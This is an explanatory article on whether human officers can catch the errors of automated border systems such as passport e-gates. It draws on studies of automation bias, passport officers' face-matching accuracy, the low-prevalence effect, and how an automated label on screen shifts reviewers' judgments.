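# Whether a border officer can correct the errors of automated border decisions

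## What the second check is supposed to do

Automated border control uses software to make or prepare decisions about who may cross a border. At many airports, a traveller places a passport on a reader, looks into a camera and walks through a barrier without speaking to anyone. Other programs go through airline bookings or visa applications before the journey and pick out people for closer questioning. These systems make mistakes, and governments and vendors tend to answer worries about them by saying that a human officer looks at the result and can correct it. The second check is this officer's review of the automated result.

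Chatham House, the London policy institute, has collected several assurances of human involvement in automated border decisions. Australian officials have said publicly that a human makes the final decision even where AI informs it. British officials have said in evidence that immigration procedures keep a "human in the loop", and firms often develop border products on the understanding that they will only inform a person's decision. Similar assurances appear in other areas of government. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, counted 41 policy documents, from statutes to vendors' manuals, that call for people to oversee government software.

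In its strongest form, the argument for the second check depends on the officer making different mistakes from the machine, not on the officer being better at the machine's task. A face-matching system scores how alike two face images are and calls them a match above a set threshold. The officer can also ask the traveller where she is staying or look through her old passport stamps. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* that reviewers can consider scars and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. Risk-screening software judges a person from data about groups, and Forti (2024) reports in *Addressing Algorithmic Errors in Data-Driven Border Control Procedures* that the European Union databases behind it have long contained misspelt and badly transliterated names. The officer may spot such errors by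 looking at the passport, and has the legal power to act on them.

The arithmetic also seems to support a second check. If software wrongly stops one genuine traveller in a hundred, and an officer reverses four out of five of those mistakes, only one genuine traveller in five hundred stays stopped. Even a fairly mediocre reviewer would help a good deal. Reviewers do sometimes catch errors in practice. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes.

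### The systems and the officer's place beside them

*Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders and their risks* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) sorts the systems into four kinds. Biometric systems compare a traveller's face or fingerprints with stored ones. Risk assessment systems, including those that score visa applications, check a person's data against profiles and watchlists. Lie and emotion detectors have so far only been tested in Europe. The fourth kind, drones and cameras that monitor the border, matters less for the second check because it mostly locates people and does not make decisions about them.

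The most familiar of these machines is the passport gate, or e-gate, a self-service barrier that typically checks whether the passport is genuine, then whether the traveller's face matches the stored photograph, then whether the traveller has permission to enter. Yang and colleagues write that officials check identity by hand if the biometric comparison fails. In the United States, the border agency's matching service automates comparisons that officers used to make from travel documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS finalizes rule expanding biometric entry exit to foreign visitors*. The agency already uses face recognition throughout commercial air arrivals, as Bloomberg Government's *US to Photograph All Non-Americans Entering, Exiting Country* reported.

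An officer can have one of several roles in such a system. She may review every case, with both the machine's result and the traveller in front of her. She may see only the travellers or files that the system refers to her. She may supervise a row of gates and step in when something looks wrong, or she may hear a complaint weeks later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the field's usual terms. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is the slowest approach and becomes rubber-stamping when cases come fast.

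The second check is weakest when it depends on a complaint. Green argues that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use their right to complain. Forti adds that shared databases make it hard to establish who entered the wrong data. Complaints also miss cases where someone was wrongly let in, because that person won't complain.

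### One traveller stopped, one let through

For example, a woman may have lost weight since her passport photograph was taken nine years ago. The gate's score comparing the photograph with her image at the gate falls just below the threshold, so the barrier stays shut. This is a false rejection, which means that a system or a person stops someone who should have been passed. The second check corrects the error when an officer looks at her, asks a few questions and lets her in.

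Suppose a man travels on the passport of a cousin who looks like him, his score is just over the threshold, and the barrier opens. This is a false acceptance, which happens when a system or a person passes someone who should have been stopped. Because the gate does not refer him to an officer, even an officer with perfect eyesight and unlimited time at the referral desk could not correct the error.

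The chance that a second check corrects an error is the chance that the case reaches the officer, multiplied by the chance that she then recognises the error and the chance that she then overrules the machine. When officers review only referrals, the first of these is zero for a false acceptance, so better training or more staff at the desk cannot help correct it. Something outside the face comparison may still catch the error. The cousin's passport might be on a list of stolen documents, or an officer might pull travellers aside at random. Risk screening has the same limitation. Officers who review hits, the results that mark a traveller for further examination, can clear an innocent passenger, but they never open the file of a smuggler whom the software scored as harmless.

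| Where the officer stands | Does a false rejection reach her? | Does a false acceptance reach her? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every case | Yes | Yes |
| Reviews referrals only | Yes | Only through a different alarm or a random check |
| Supervises several gates | Yes, when a gate signals | Only if she notices the traveller unprompted |
| Hears complaints later | If the traveller complains | No |

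An agency can let fewer impostors through by raising the match threshold, but the gate will then reject more genuine travellers. If an officer checks the travellers it rejects, a strict gate therefore replaces some errors that no officer would see with errors that an officer can fix, though queues get longer. This design is sensible, but the impostors who still pass are the closest lookalikes, and Edakoth and colleagues found that people also make more mistakes when comparing lookalikes.

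The officer at the referral desk can also reverse a correct rejection by the gate. According to the same researchers, modern systems given good images can keep false rejections below 1% while accepting fewer than one in a million pairs of different people. Suppose 10,000 people use a bank of gates, one of them is an impostor, and the gates refuse 1% of the genuine travellers. The officer then sees about a hundred genuine travellers, plus the impostor if the gate worked correctly. If she lets them all through, she is right about 99% of the time but admits an impostor the gate had stopped.

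### Five conditions

For the assurance to be a good one, five things have to be true together:

1. The wrong case reaches the officer.
2. The officer can recognise the error.
3. The machine's answer does not sway the officer.
4. The officer has the time, the authority and the incentive to overrule.
5. Overruling is right more often than it is wrong.

Policy writing covers the middle of this list fairly well. Chatham House says effective control depends on the reviewer having expertise, information that did not come from the AI, and the authority, in law and in practice, to reject the AI's result. It also warns that many asylum systems are short of money and training and open to political pressure. Seven of the 41 documents in Green's survey call for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it and weighs all the relevant information.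 These requirements all apply once a case reaches the reviewer and don't address whether the wrongly decided cases get that far.

The condition about overruling is more demanding than it looks. Write *e* for the share of reviewed results that are wrong, *h* for the chance that the officer overrules a wrong result, and *f* for the chance that she overrules a correct one. If every error counts alike, overruling does more good than harm only when

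*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If one result in a hundred is wrong and the officer reverses 80% of the wrong ones, *f* has to stay below about 0.8%. The more accurate the machine, the fewer correct results the officer can wrongly reverse before she adds more errors than she removes. Some errors at a border matter more than others, and an agency may reasonably accept many needless delays to stop one dangerous person, but it then has to state how many.

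Five cases test these conditions in practice: British passport gates, a European lie detector called iBorderCtrl, the screening of air passengers in the European Union, visa scoring, and a face-recognition app used by American immigration agents. European and British law also sets duties for the reviewer. The condition with the longest record of laboratory research is that the machine's answer should not sway the officer. Most of that research comes from aviation.

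### Following the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's result, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

The experiment cited most often for this is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and the map were always right but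 the aid could be wrong. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, Skitka reports that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even with a correct gauge or map in front of them. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none. The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind faith is a poor explanation for their errors. Those who made more errors did tend to agree, though, that the aid let them off-load responsibility.

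Over all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided group, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The unaided group did better according to the published abstract, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aided students got about eleven more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the twelve faulty ones. At those rates, the aid would stop improving overall results once roughly one event in five was faulty, although people might well rely less on an aid that bad. So the experiment doesn't support switching the machine off. It does undercut the claim that the person beside the machine will catch its failures, since the aided students caught fewer of them than the unaided group.

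How far this applies to border officers is uncertain. The students were amateurs working for course credit, and they had to operate a joystick at the same time. But they also had instruments they knew to be infallible, and one glance at them would have settled every case. An officer comparing a face with a photograph has no such instrument.

Professional skill does not seem to prevent automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes related trials in which trained pilots received a false engine-fire message in a simulator. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then stated on a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices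 and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They attributed the bias largely to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people stop attending to the one the machine covers, and ordering them to verify does little to bring their attention back.

A second experiment in Skitka's report, in which 144 students did the same task alone or in pairs, mostly bears them out. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's directives or showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. Briefing students on the two kinds of error helped somewhat. Briefed students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, against 3.84 after ordinary training. The briefing did not reduce omissions, the kind of error that matters when a gate fails to flag an impostor.

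Some more recent evidence is encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the West Point military academy a target-identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. The researchers think training is a likely reason, but say they cannot prove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. However, Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that "over-reliance" is a loose label for several mechanisms, and that training or new procedures will not address all of them.

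### Overruling the machine when it is right

People can also rely too little on automation. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called this disuse and defined it as neglect or underutilization. At a border, this means overruling or ignoring an automated aid that is more reliable than the officer using it. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the thing it detects is. Terrorists are extremely rare among airline passengers, so even a good screening system can flag a long run of innocent people, and officers may learn to discount its alerts.

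Wrongly overriding a system can have consequences as bad as those of deference. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. Green reports that American judges often override a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, which raises detention rates. He counts these overrides as harmful, though a judge who cares more about preventing crime than about avoiding needless detention might not.

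Whether people defer to a machine or overrule it may depend on when they see its answer. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) compares experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was there. Some students saw an automated detector's verdict before they answered. They went wrong on 27% of the pictures that the detector had got wrong and on 13% of those it had got right, so they were more prone to follow it wrongly than to reject it wrongly. Other students answered first and saw the verdict afterwards. At the end they could choose whether a cash-value reward would depend on their own answers or on the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own. That choice was about the detector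 as a whole, not any single picture, so it is only indirect evidence of how an officer would treat one result. The experimenters could call the choice a mistake because they had counted both the students' errors and the detector's. Nobody can judge whether an officer is mistaken to overrule a passport gate without knowing how well she compares faces on her own.

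## How well passport officers compare faces unaided

People recognise friends and relatives in almost any photograph, but they are bad at comparing two images of a stranger. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report that average accuracy on tests with unfamiliar faces is often only 70–80%, when guessing would usually give 50%. Most people who take these tests are students or online volunteers. Psychologists expected passport officers, who compare strangers' faces for a living, to do better.

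### Passport officers in Sydney

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office on ordinary working days. These officers issue passports rather than guard a border, but they routinely check applicants against photographs. They averaged more than eight years in the job, and nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature.

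In the test closest to border work, 34 students walked from desk to desk, each handing over a numbered card. The officer typed in the number, and her laptop showed a photograph either of that student or of a similar-looking student of the same sex. She had ten seconds to say whether the photograph showed the student in front of her. The students couldn't see the screen and didn't know when the photograph was of someone else, so their behaviour couldn't reveal a mismatch.

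The 30 officers who took this test wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the false ones. The photographs were small, which may have made the task harder, but in other ways it was easier than real work. Each valid photograph was only a few days old, while a passport photograph can be ten years old. The researchers also had only 17 students from whom to choose each lookalike, while a real impostor can search much more widely. Rob Jenkins, one of the researchers, said in the University of Aberdeen's *Passport study reveals vulnerability in photo-ID security checks* that it would be reasonable to expect similar performance at British passport control.

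Two years later the researchers ran another test with older photographs. On a screen, 27 officers and 38 untrained students compared a new picture with either a two-year-old picture or an official ID photograph. Together, the two groups accepted only 70.9% of the genuine pairs but correctly rejected 89.4% of the pairs that showed two different people. The officers took much longer over each pair and were no more accurate overall than the students, though they accepted more of the genuine pairs that included an official ID photograph. On a standard face-matching test the officers averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could be due to chance.

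In the live test the commoner error was to accept a false photograph, while with the older photographs it was to reject a genuine pair. Signal detection theory helps to describe this change. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well she tells genuine pairs from mismatches, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she demands before giving one of the answers. If *H* is the share of genuine pairs she accepts, *F* is the share of mismatches she accepts, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

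sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A criterion of zero means no bias, and a negative one means a bias towards answering "same person". The average rates give a sensitivity of about 2.6 and a criterion of −0.24 for the live test, and about 1.8 and +0.35 for the older photographs. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and the second pair includes the students. They suggest that with older photographs people were worse at telling faces apart and more inclined to answer "different". An officer who looks at old passport photographs all day may therefore delay many genuine travellers.

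### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the same face under another name, and an officer looks through the closest results. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated this task with real passport images. They used the passport office's own software to find the eight most similar faces in a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, they replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list. The software did not indicate whether any face was a match, and the researchers shuffled the order of the faces.

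Ordinary passport officers got 48.1% of the lists right and untrained people got 47.6%. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% and caught no fraud. The officers used this software in their daily work and checked an average of 60 such lists a day.

Part of the difficulty was that the two pictures of the same adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. But people also did badly when the applicant was not in the list, which ageing can't explain. The researchers attribute this to the size of the database, because a search through millions of faces turns up strangers who look very much like the applicant. As software gets better at finding similar faces, the comparisons left to people get harder. In a separate experiment, students found children harder to match than adults, getting 39.0% of the lists right for children aged 6 to 13 and 45.1% for adults in their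 forties.

Seven facial examiners did much better, getting 69.1% of the lists right. These specialists investigate suspected fraud, and some give evidence in court. They picked a wrong face less often than the others, but were just as likely to say "not there" when the applicant was in the list. White and colleagues could not tell whether training, working alongside other experts or natural ability made the difference. Even with far more training and practice than the ordinary officers, the examiners got nearly a third of the lists wrong.

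### Experience and natural ability

Officers with longer service were not more accurate in any of the Sydney tests. Lander, Bruce and Bindemann (2018), in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, point out that the lowest score on the standard test, below 60%, came from an officer with over 20 years in the job, and the highest, 95%, from one of the least experienced. A likely reason that accuracy does not rise with experience is that officers rarely find out whether they were right.

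Evidence from Germany is more favourable. Wirth and Carbon (2017), in *An easy game for frauds?*, tested passport officers there, and Mueller and colleagues report that the officers did better than novices. Mueller and colleagues suggest that initial training may explain this advantage, since the officers' accuracy fell with years of employment. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, list the same experiment among those in which experience did not help. That description fits the decline but omits the officers' lead over novices. Weatherford and colleagues also describe an experiment by Towler and colleagues, with a sample of 204, in which passport-issuing officers did better than novices, with a somewhat larger lead on harder tasks.

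The Sydney results do not hold for every group of officers. *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* reviews 29 tests that compared professionals with novices, 12 of which found no significant difference. Facial examiners and police "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, consistently did better. Ordinary border officers belong to neither group, and the best guess is that they are about as good as untrained people or modestly better.

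Since officers differ so much, an agency could probably gain more by choosing good ones than by keeping its staff longer. White and colleagues recommend selecting officers for ability in both papers, but Lander and colleagues see practical difficulties with this. Of seven people with extraordinary face-recognition ability, three beat a control group on one matching test and five on another, but only two beat it on both. Many people also do well one day and worse the next, so a short test at recruitment would not be enough. Training has had mixed results. Telling people after each pair of faces whether they were right improves accuracy, but one course lasting several days raised scores by only about 5% and did not help with new faces.

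### When impostors are rare

About half of the cases in the Sydney tests were false, but almost every traveller at a border is genuine, which may make impostors harder to catch. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, showed people pairs of faces and varied how many were mismatches. By Mueller and colleagues' account, people missed 25% of the mismatches when they made up half the pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Papesh gives the second figure as 45% in Scientific American's *How hard is it to catch a fake passport*, and adds that a second look at some of the pairs did not solve the problem.

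Weatherford and colleagues found the same effect in people who check identity documents at work. In one experiment, about 700 people compared a video of a face with the photograph in a US passport, including 135 who said they worked as border, transport-security or police officers or as security guards. When only a tenth of the passports were false, professionals and non-professionals alike let a larger share of them through. Rarity reduced sensitivity, but it had a much larger effect on the criterion, as people wanted more evidence before they would say "different". Wanting more evidence lets impostors through, but it also keeps genuine travellers from being wrongly challenged. It is a reasonable habit for someone who sees almost only genuine documents, because a changed face usually does mean age, weight or new glasses.

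*Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* cites two studies that found no low-prevalence effect. A thesis, *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables*, pooled earlier experiments and found no significant effect of how common mismatches were. In the thesis's own experiment, knowing the true rate of mismatches reduced the effect. Feedback helps in training, but Weatherford and colleagues report that it made the low-prevalence effect worse in one of their earlier experiments, perhaps because being told the right answer each time also taught people how rare mismatches were.

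Real impostors are far rarer than one in ten. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects arriving travellers, announced in October 2026 that its face checks had verified more than a billion travellers and had caught more than 2,300 people using another identity since 2018 (Infobae, 2026). That is roughly one detected impostor for every 435,000 travellers. They seem to be rarer still at airports. DHS OIG's *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of CBP's parent department, counted 39 among 51.1 million air arrivals, or one in 1.3 million. Gilmer's *Facial Scans Catch ‘Impostors’ at Border as Agencies Embrace Use* reported, when the national total was just over 1,000, that the "vast majority" had been caught at the Mexican border in the year after face recognition was introduced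 at its pedestrian crossings.

These totals leave out the impostors who got through. But even if CBP had caught only one impostor in ten, the true rate would be about one in 43,000. No experiment has measured officers' accuracy when impostors are that rare, and such an experiment would be hard to run because an officer might have to look at tens of thousands of faces before meeting one impostor.

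### An illustration with 100,000 travellers

Suppose 100,000 people use a bank of passport gates and ten of them are impostors. The gates stop all ten and wrongly reject 5% of the genuine travellers. An officer then compares every rejected traveller with the passport photograph, and makes errors at the rates from the live test in Sydney. These numbers are illustrative. Ten impostors is many more than we would expect from the American totals, and a good modern gate rejects fewer than 5% of genuine travellers.

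| | Genuine travellers | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the gates | 99,990 | 10 |
| Go to the officer | about 5,000 | 10 |
| Officer lets in | about 4,700 | 1.4 |
| Officer still holds | about 300 | 8.6 |

The officer corrects about 4,700 of the gates' errors and, on average, lets in one or two impostors the gates had stopped, so she greatly reduces the total number of errors. Compared with leaving everyone the gates reject at the barrier, overruling the gates would do more harm than good only if admitting one impostor were worse than stranding about 3,400 genuine travellers. But the realistic alternative is to give every rejected traveller a fuller inspection, which takes time and staff.

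The result depends heavily on which error rates apply. With the rates for older photographs, the officer would let in about one of the ten impostors but still hold some 1,450 genuine travellers. If the low-prevalence effect led her to miss half of the mismatches, she would let in five impostors. This is a serious possibility, because only about one in 500 of the people sent to her is an impostor. She also knows that the gate has already rejected each of them, which may change how she sees their faces.

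The American airport figures show a similar mix. Officers sent about 23,000 travellers aged 14 or over to further inspection because their faces did not match their documents. Thirty-nine impostors were found, one for every 590 people referred. The referral rate was far lower than in the illustration, at about one traveller in 2,200.

### Questions, fingerprints and documents

An officer at the border can also question the traveller, and an impostor may not know the answers or become nervous. The Sydney test deliberately excluded such clues, so its 14% applies only to face comparison. If questioning caught half of the impostors who had passed that comparison, the 1.4 in the illustration would fall to 0.7. Half is a guess, and a well-prepared cousin of the passport holder might answer every question correctly.

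Fingerprints would give stronger evidence because they don't depend on how well the officer compares faces, but they help only if the agency already holds prints from the passport's rightful owner. The United States has also moved away from taking them routinely. According to HSToday, foreign travellers who have visited before may no longer have to give fingerprints, because the face check confirms who they are. A CBP official said in Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a ‘bedrock’ of traveler identification, CBP official says* (2026) that the agency could not take photographs or fingerprints in vehicle lanes at land borders, because doing so "would just shut down commerce". By October CBP had begun to install face-recognition equipment in some of those lanes.

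Checking the document works well against forgeries. Biometric Update's *Inspector general finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents* describes a case at Nogales, Arizona, in which a person with fraudulent papers got past the first officer in a vehicle lane, but a later inspection caught the fraud. Checking the document works much less well against a lookalike carrying someone else's genuine passport. Lander and colleagues describe this as the alternative to forgery now that modern passports are hard to alter. They also report that people are worse at spotting mismatched faces when the photograph is in an identity document.

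In covert tests in 2018 and 2019, CBP officers did not always identify testers who posed as impostors. In response, CBP told officers to send travellers aged 14 or over to a separate, fuller inspection whenever the face did not match the document, and required a supervisor's approval before release. It later changed the software so that the first officer could no longer override a mismatch. DHS OIG found that officers followed the procedure, but its audit did not cover impostors whom the fuller inspection failed to recognise.

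## What happens when the screen already says "same" or "different"

The officers in Sydney compared faces without being shown an answer. An officer who reviews a passport gate's result usually knows what it was, and her screen may show it beside the two faces. She can correct a wrong result only if she reaches her own conclusion despite knowing the gate's. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people do this.

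### Three experiments with labelled faces

Each experiment used a new group of 30 students from the University of Kent, who looked at 210 pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair was a portrait in even lighting, and the other came from a student ID card, with whatever pose and expression the cardholder had chosen. In 195 pairs, both photographs showed the same person. The other 15 were mismatches, which the researchers made by pairing people with similar hair colour, face shape and eyebrows.

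A coloured label on the screen imitated the display that gate operators use: green for "same", red for "different" and yellow for "unresolved". The researchers chose the labels themselves instead of using a face-matching system. They made 60% of the labels right and 20% wrong, and marked the other 20% "unresolved", like the cases a gate hands over without an answer.

In the first experiment, the researchers told students to ignore the labels. In the second, they told students that most labels were right but some were not, so they should check each pair carefully.

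| Pairs | Instruction | Accuracy with right label | Accuracy with "unresolved" | Accuracy with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Ignore the label | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Mismatches | Ignore the label | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Genuine | Check the label | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Mismatches | Check the label | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who tried to ignore the labels still did worse when the labels were wrong, and those who tried to check them were affected about twice as much. The worst result for a border agency came from mismatched pairs in the second experiment. A correct "different" label hardly improved accuracy compared with no verdict, but a wrong "same" label lowered it by 21 percentage points, to about the level of guessing. In that experiment, students did reliably worse with wrong labels than with "unresolved" ones for both kinds of pair. The first experiment found a difference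 in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

The third experiment was designed to build trust first. For the first 70 pairs, students learned after each answer whether they were right, and wrong labels appeared only in the last 70. In those pairs, accuracy on genuine pairs was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones, and accuracy on mismatches was 39 points lower. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to conditions at a border, where an officer may see a long run of correct results before a wrong one.

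The 39-point figure is uncertain, though. The last 70 pairs included only one mismatch with a wrong label, so the figure for wrong labels comes from one answer per student, or 30 answers in all. The feedback may also have taught students how rare mismatches were, which would make them miss more of them, whatever the label. With "unresolved" on the screen, they got only 40% of the mismatches right, against 63% and 69% in the earlier experiments. In this experiment too, the gap between wrong labels and no verdict was not statistically reliable.

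In the second experiment, the students overruled 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" ones. Leaving aside the unresolved pairs, each student saw 126 right labels and 42 wrong ones, and on average overruled about 20 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. With a quarter of the labels wrong, overruling therefore did slightly more good than harm. At the same rates, it would do more harm than good if fewer than about one label in five were wrong.

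Gates make far fewer errors than that across all travellers. Fysh and Bindemann cite projections by Frontex, the European Union's border agency, of 0.1% for false acceptances and 5–10% for false rejections. At the referral desk, however, nearly every traveller is genuine, so an officer who overrules the gate's rejection is usually correcting an error.

### Verdicts from a person and from a computer

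*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports a larger test with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. The researchers excluded 33 people who made mistakes on pairs of celebrity faces that should have been easy. The volunteers were given a paper booklet of 12 difficult pairs, half of them matches and half mismatches. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people to absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person.

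One group saw no labels. The researchers told a second group that a person had already judged each pair, and a third group that a computer had. Within these two groups, half the volunteers saw a given pair marked "same" and the other half "different". Any difference between their answers therefore came from the label, not the faces.

If "not sure" counts as "different", volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of mismatched pairs marked "same", 17% of those marked "different", and 19% of those with no mark. The effect on genuine pairs was smaller. Volunteers accepted 72% of those marked "same", 66% of those marked "different", and 70% of those with no mark.

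It made no difference whether the verdict supposedly came from a person or a computer. The verdict changed the rate of false acceptances by 8.7 percentage points in the computer group and 8.3 in the human group. Yet when asked beforehand, 18% of the human group said they did not trust a human to identify someone, while 8% of the computer group said they did not trust a computer to do so.

So people may be responding to any earlier verdict, whether it came from a machine or a person, and "automation bias" may be too narrow a name. Some border procedures require a supervisor to approve an officer's finding, as the American one does for travellers whose faces do not match their documents. If the result carries over to these procedures, a supervisor who has seen the officer's answer is not giving an independent opinion.

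### How a label changes the answer

A person who accepts more mismatches may have become worse at telling faces apart (lower sensitivity) or more willing to answer "same" (a lower criterion). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate the difference with two overlapping bell curves. For faces, one curve would show how alike genuine pairs look to the viewer, and the other how alike mismatched pairs look. Genuine pairs look more alike on average, but the curves overlap because some people hardly resemble their own photographs and some strangers look alike. The viewer answers "same" whenever the likeness she perceives exceeds her criterion.

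Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. If she lowers her criterion, she accepts more genuine pairs but also more mismatches. She can accept more genuine pairs and fewer mismatches only if her sensitivity increases.

The formulas used for the Sydney tests give both measures for Maryland. For pairs marked "same", the volunteers accepted 72% of the genuine pairs and 25% of the mismatches. On a standard bell curve, these proportions correspond to *z* = 0.58 and *z* = −0.67, so

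*d′* = 0.58 − (−0.67) = 1.25, and *c* = −½ (0.58 − 0.67) ≈ 0.05.

For pairs marked "different", the proportions are 66% and 17%, which correspond to 0.41 and −0.95:

*d′* = 0.41 − (−0.95) = 1.36, and *c* = −½ (0.41 − 0.95) = 0.27.

The table below gives the published values, which avoid the rounding. The same calculation works for the second Kent experiment once the results are regrouped by label. Pairs labelled "same" were either genuine pairs with a correct label or mismatches with a wrong one. Students judged 85% of these genuine pairs and 48% of these mismatches correctly, so they accepted the other 52% of the mismatches as genuine. The Kent figures are rough because they come from group averages and there were few mismatches.

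| Experiment | Verdict shown | Genuine pairs accepted | Mismatches accepted | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| | "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| | "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, second experiment | "Unresolved" | 74% | 31% | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| | "Same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
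| | "Different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.06 |

In Maryland the label moved the criterion by 0.22 and left sensitivity almost unchanged, with differences within the margin of error. In Kent the criterion moved by about 0.6, and sensitivity was slightly lower with either label than with none. People could still tell faces apart about as well, but they needed less likeness to answer "same" when the screen already showed that answer.

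Howard and colleagues describe the change as a full step on their seven-point scale. That description fits the middle of the scale, where a label could turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person". But ratings moved by an average of 0.39 of a step across all the pairs.

Moving one's criterion is reasonable when the verdict carries information. In Kent, three out of four "same" or "different" labels were right, so a "same" label tripled the odds that a pair was genuine and a "different" label cut them to a third. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, the best criterion is 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, higher after a "different" label than after a "same" label. The students moved theirs by 0.6, so by this standard they relied on the labels too little.

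In Maryland the labels were right only half the time, so the volunteers would have done best to ignore them, but they had no way of knowing this. An officer beside a very accurate gate would make the fewest errors overall by relying on it heavily, but the more she relies on it, the fewer of its errors she will correct.

### Whether people stop looking at the faces

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students may have attended to the labels instead of the faces once they had learned to trust the labels. Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias in general in a similar way. Howard and colleagues disagree. They argue that sensitivity should have fallen if people were looking less carefully at the faces, and it did not. They conclude that the label affects people later, when they decide what to answer.

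Their evidence is good for the conditions they tested, but those conditions gave people little reason to stop examining the pairs. The volunteers had only 12 pairs to judge and no time limit, and they had not learned from the task to trust the verdicts. An officer near the end of a shift, beside a gate that is almost always right, has much more reason to glance at the label and move on. The third Kent experiment is closer to that officer's situation.

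A later experiment suggests that both explanations may be partly right. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues gave the same task to 150 people on tablets. One group saw the faces with labels, a second saw them with labels and a grey digital mask over the lower part of one face, and a third saw them with neither labels nor masks.

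Without masks, the label moved the criterion by 0.21, almost the same as before, although this group of 51 people was too small to make the shift statistically reliable by itself. With masks, the shift was 0.45, and people accepted 33% of the mismatches labelled "same", compared with 13% of those labelled "different". They were less accurate than the group without masks but just as confident.

For masked faces, sensitivity was 0.67 with "same" labels and 1.19 with "different" labels. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be chance, but we would expect it if some people looked less closely after seeing "same" on the screen. People also seem to rely more on a label when they can see less of the face. An old passport photograph might have a similar effect, though none of these experiments tested one.

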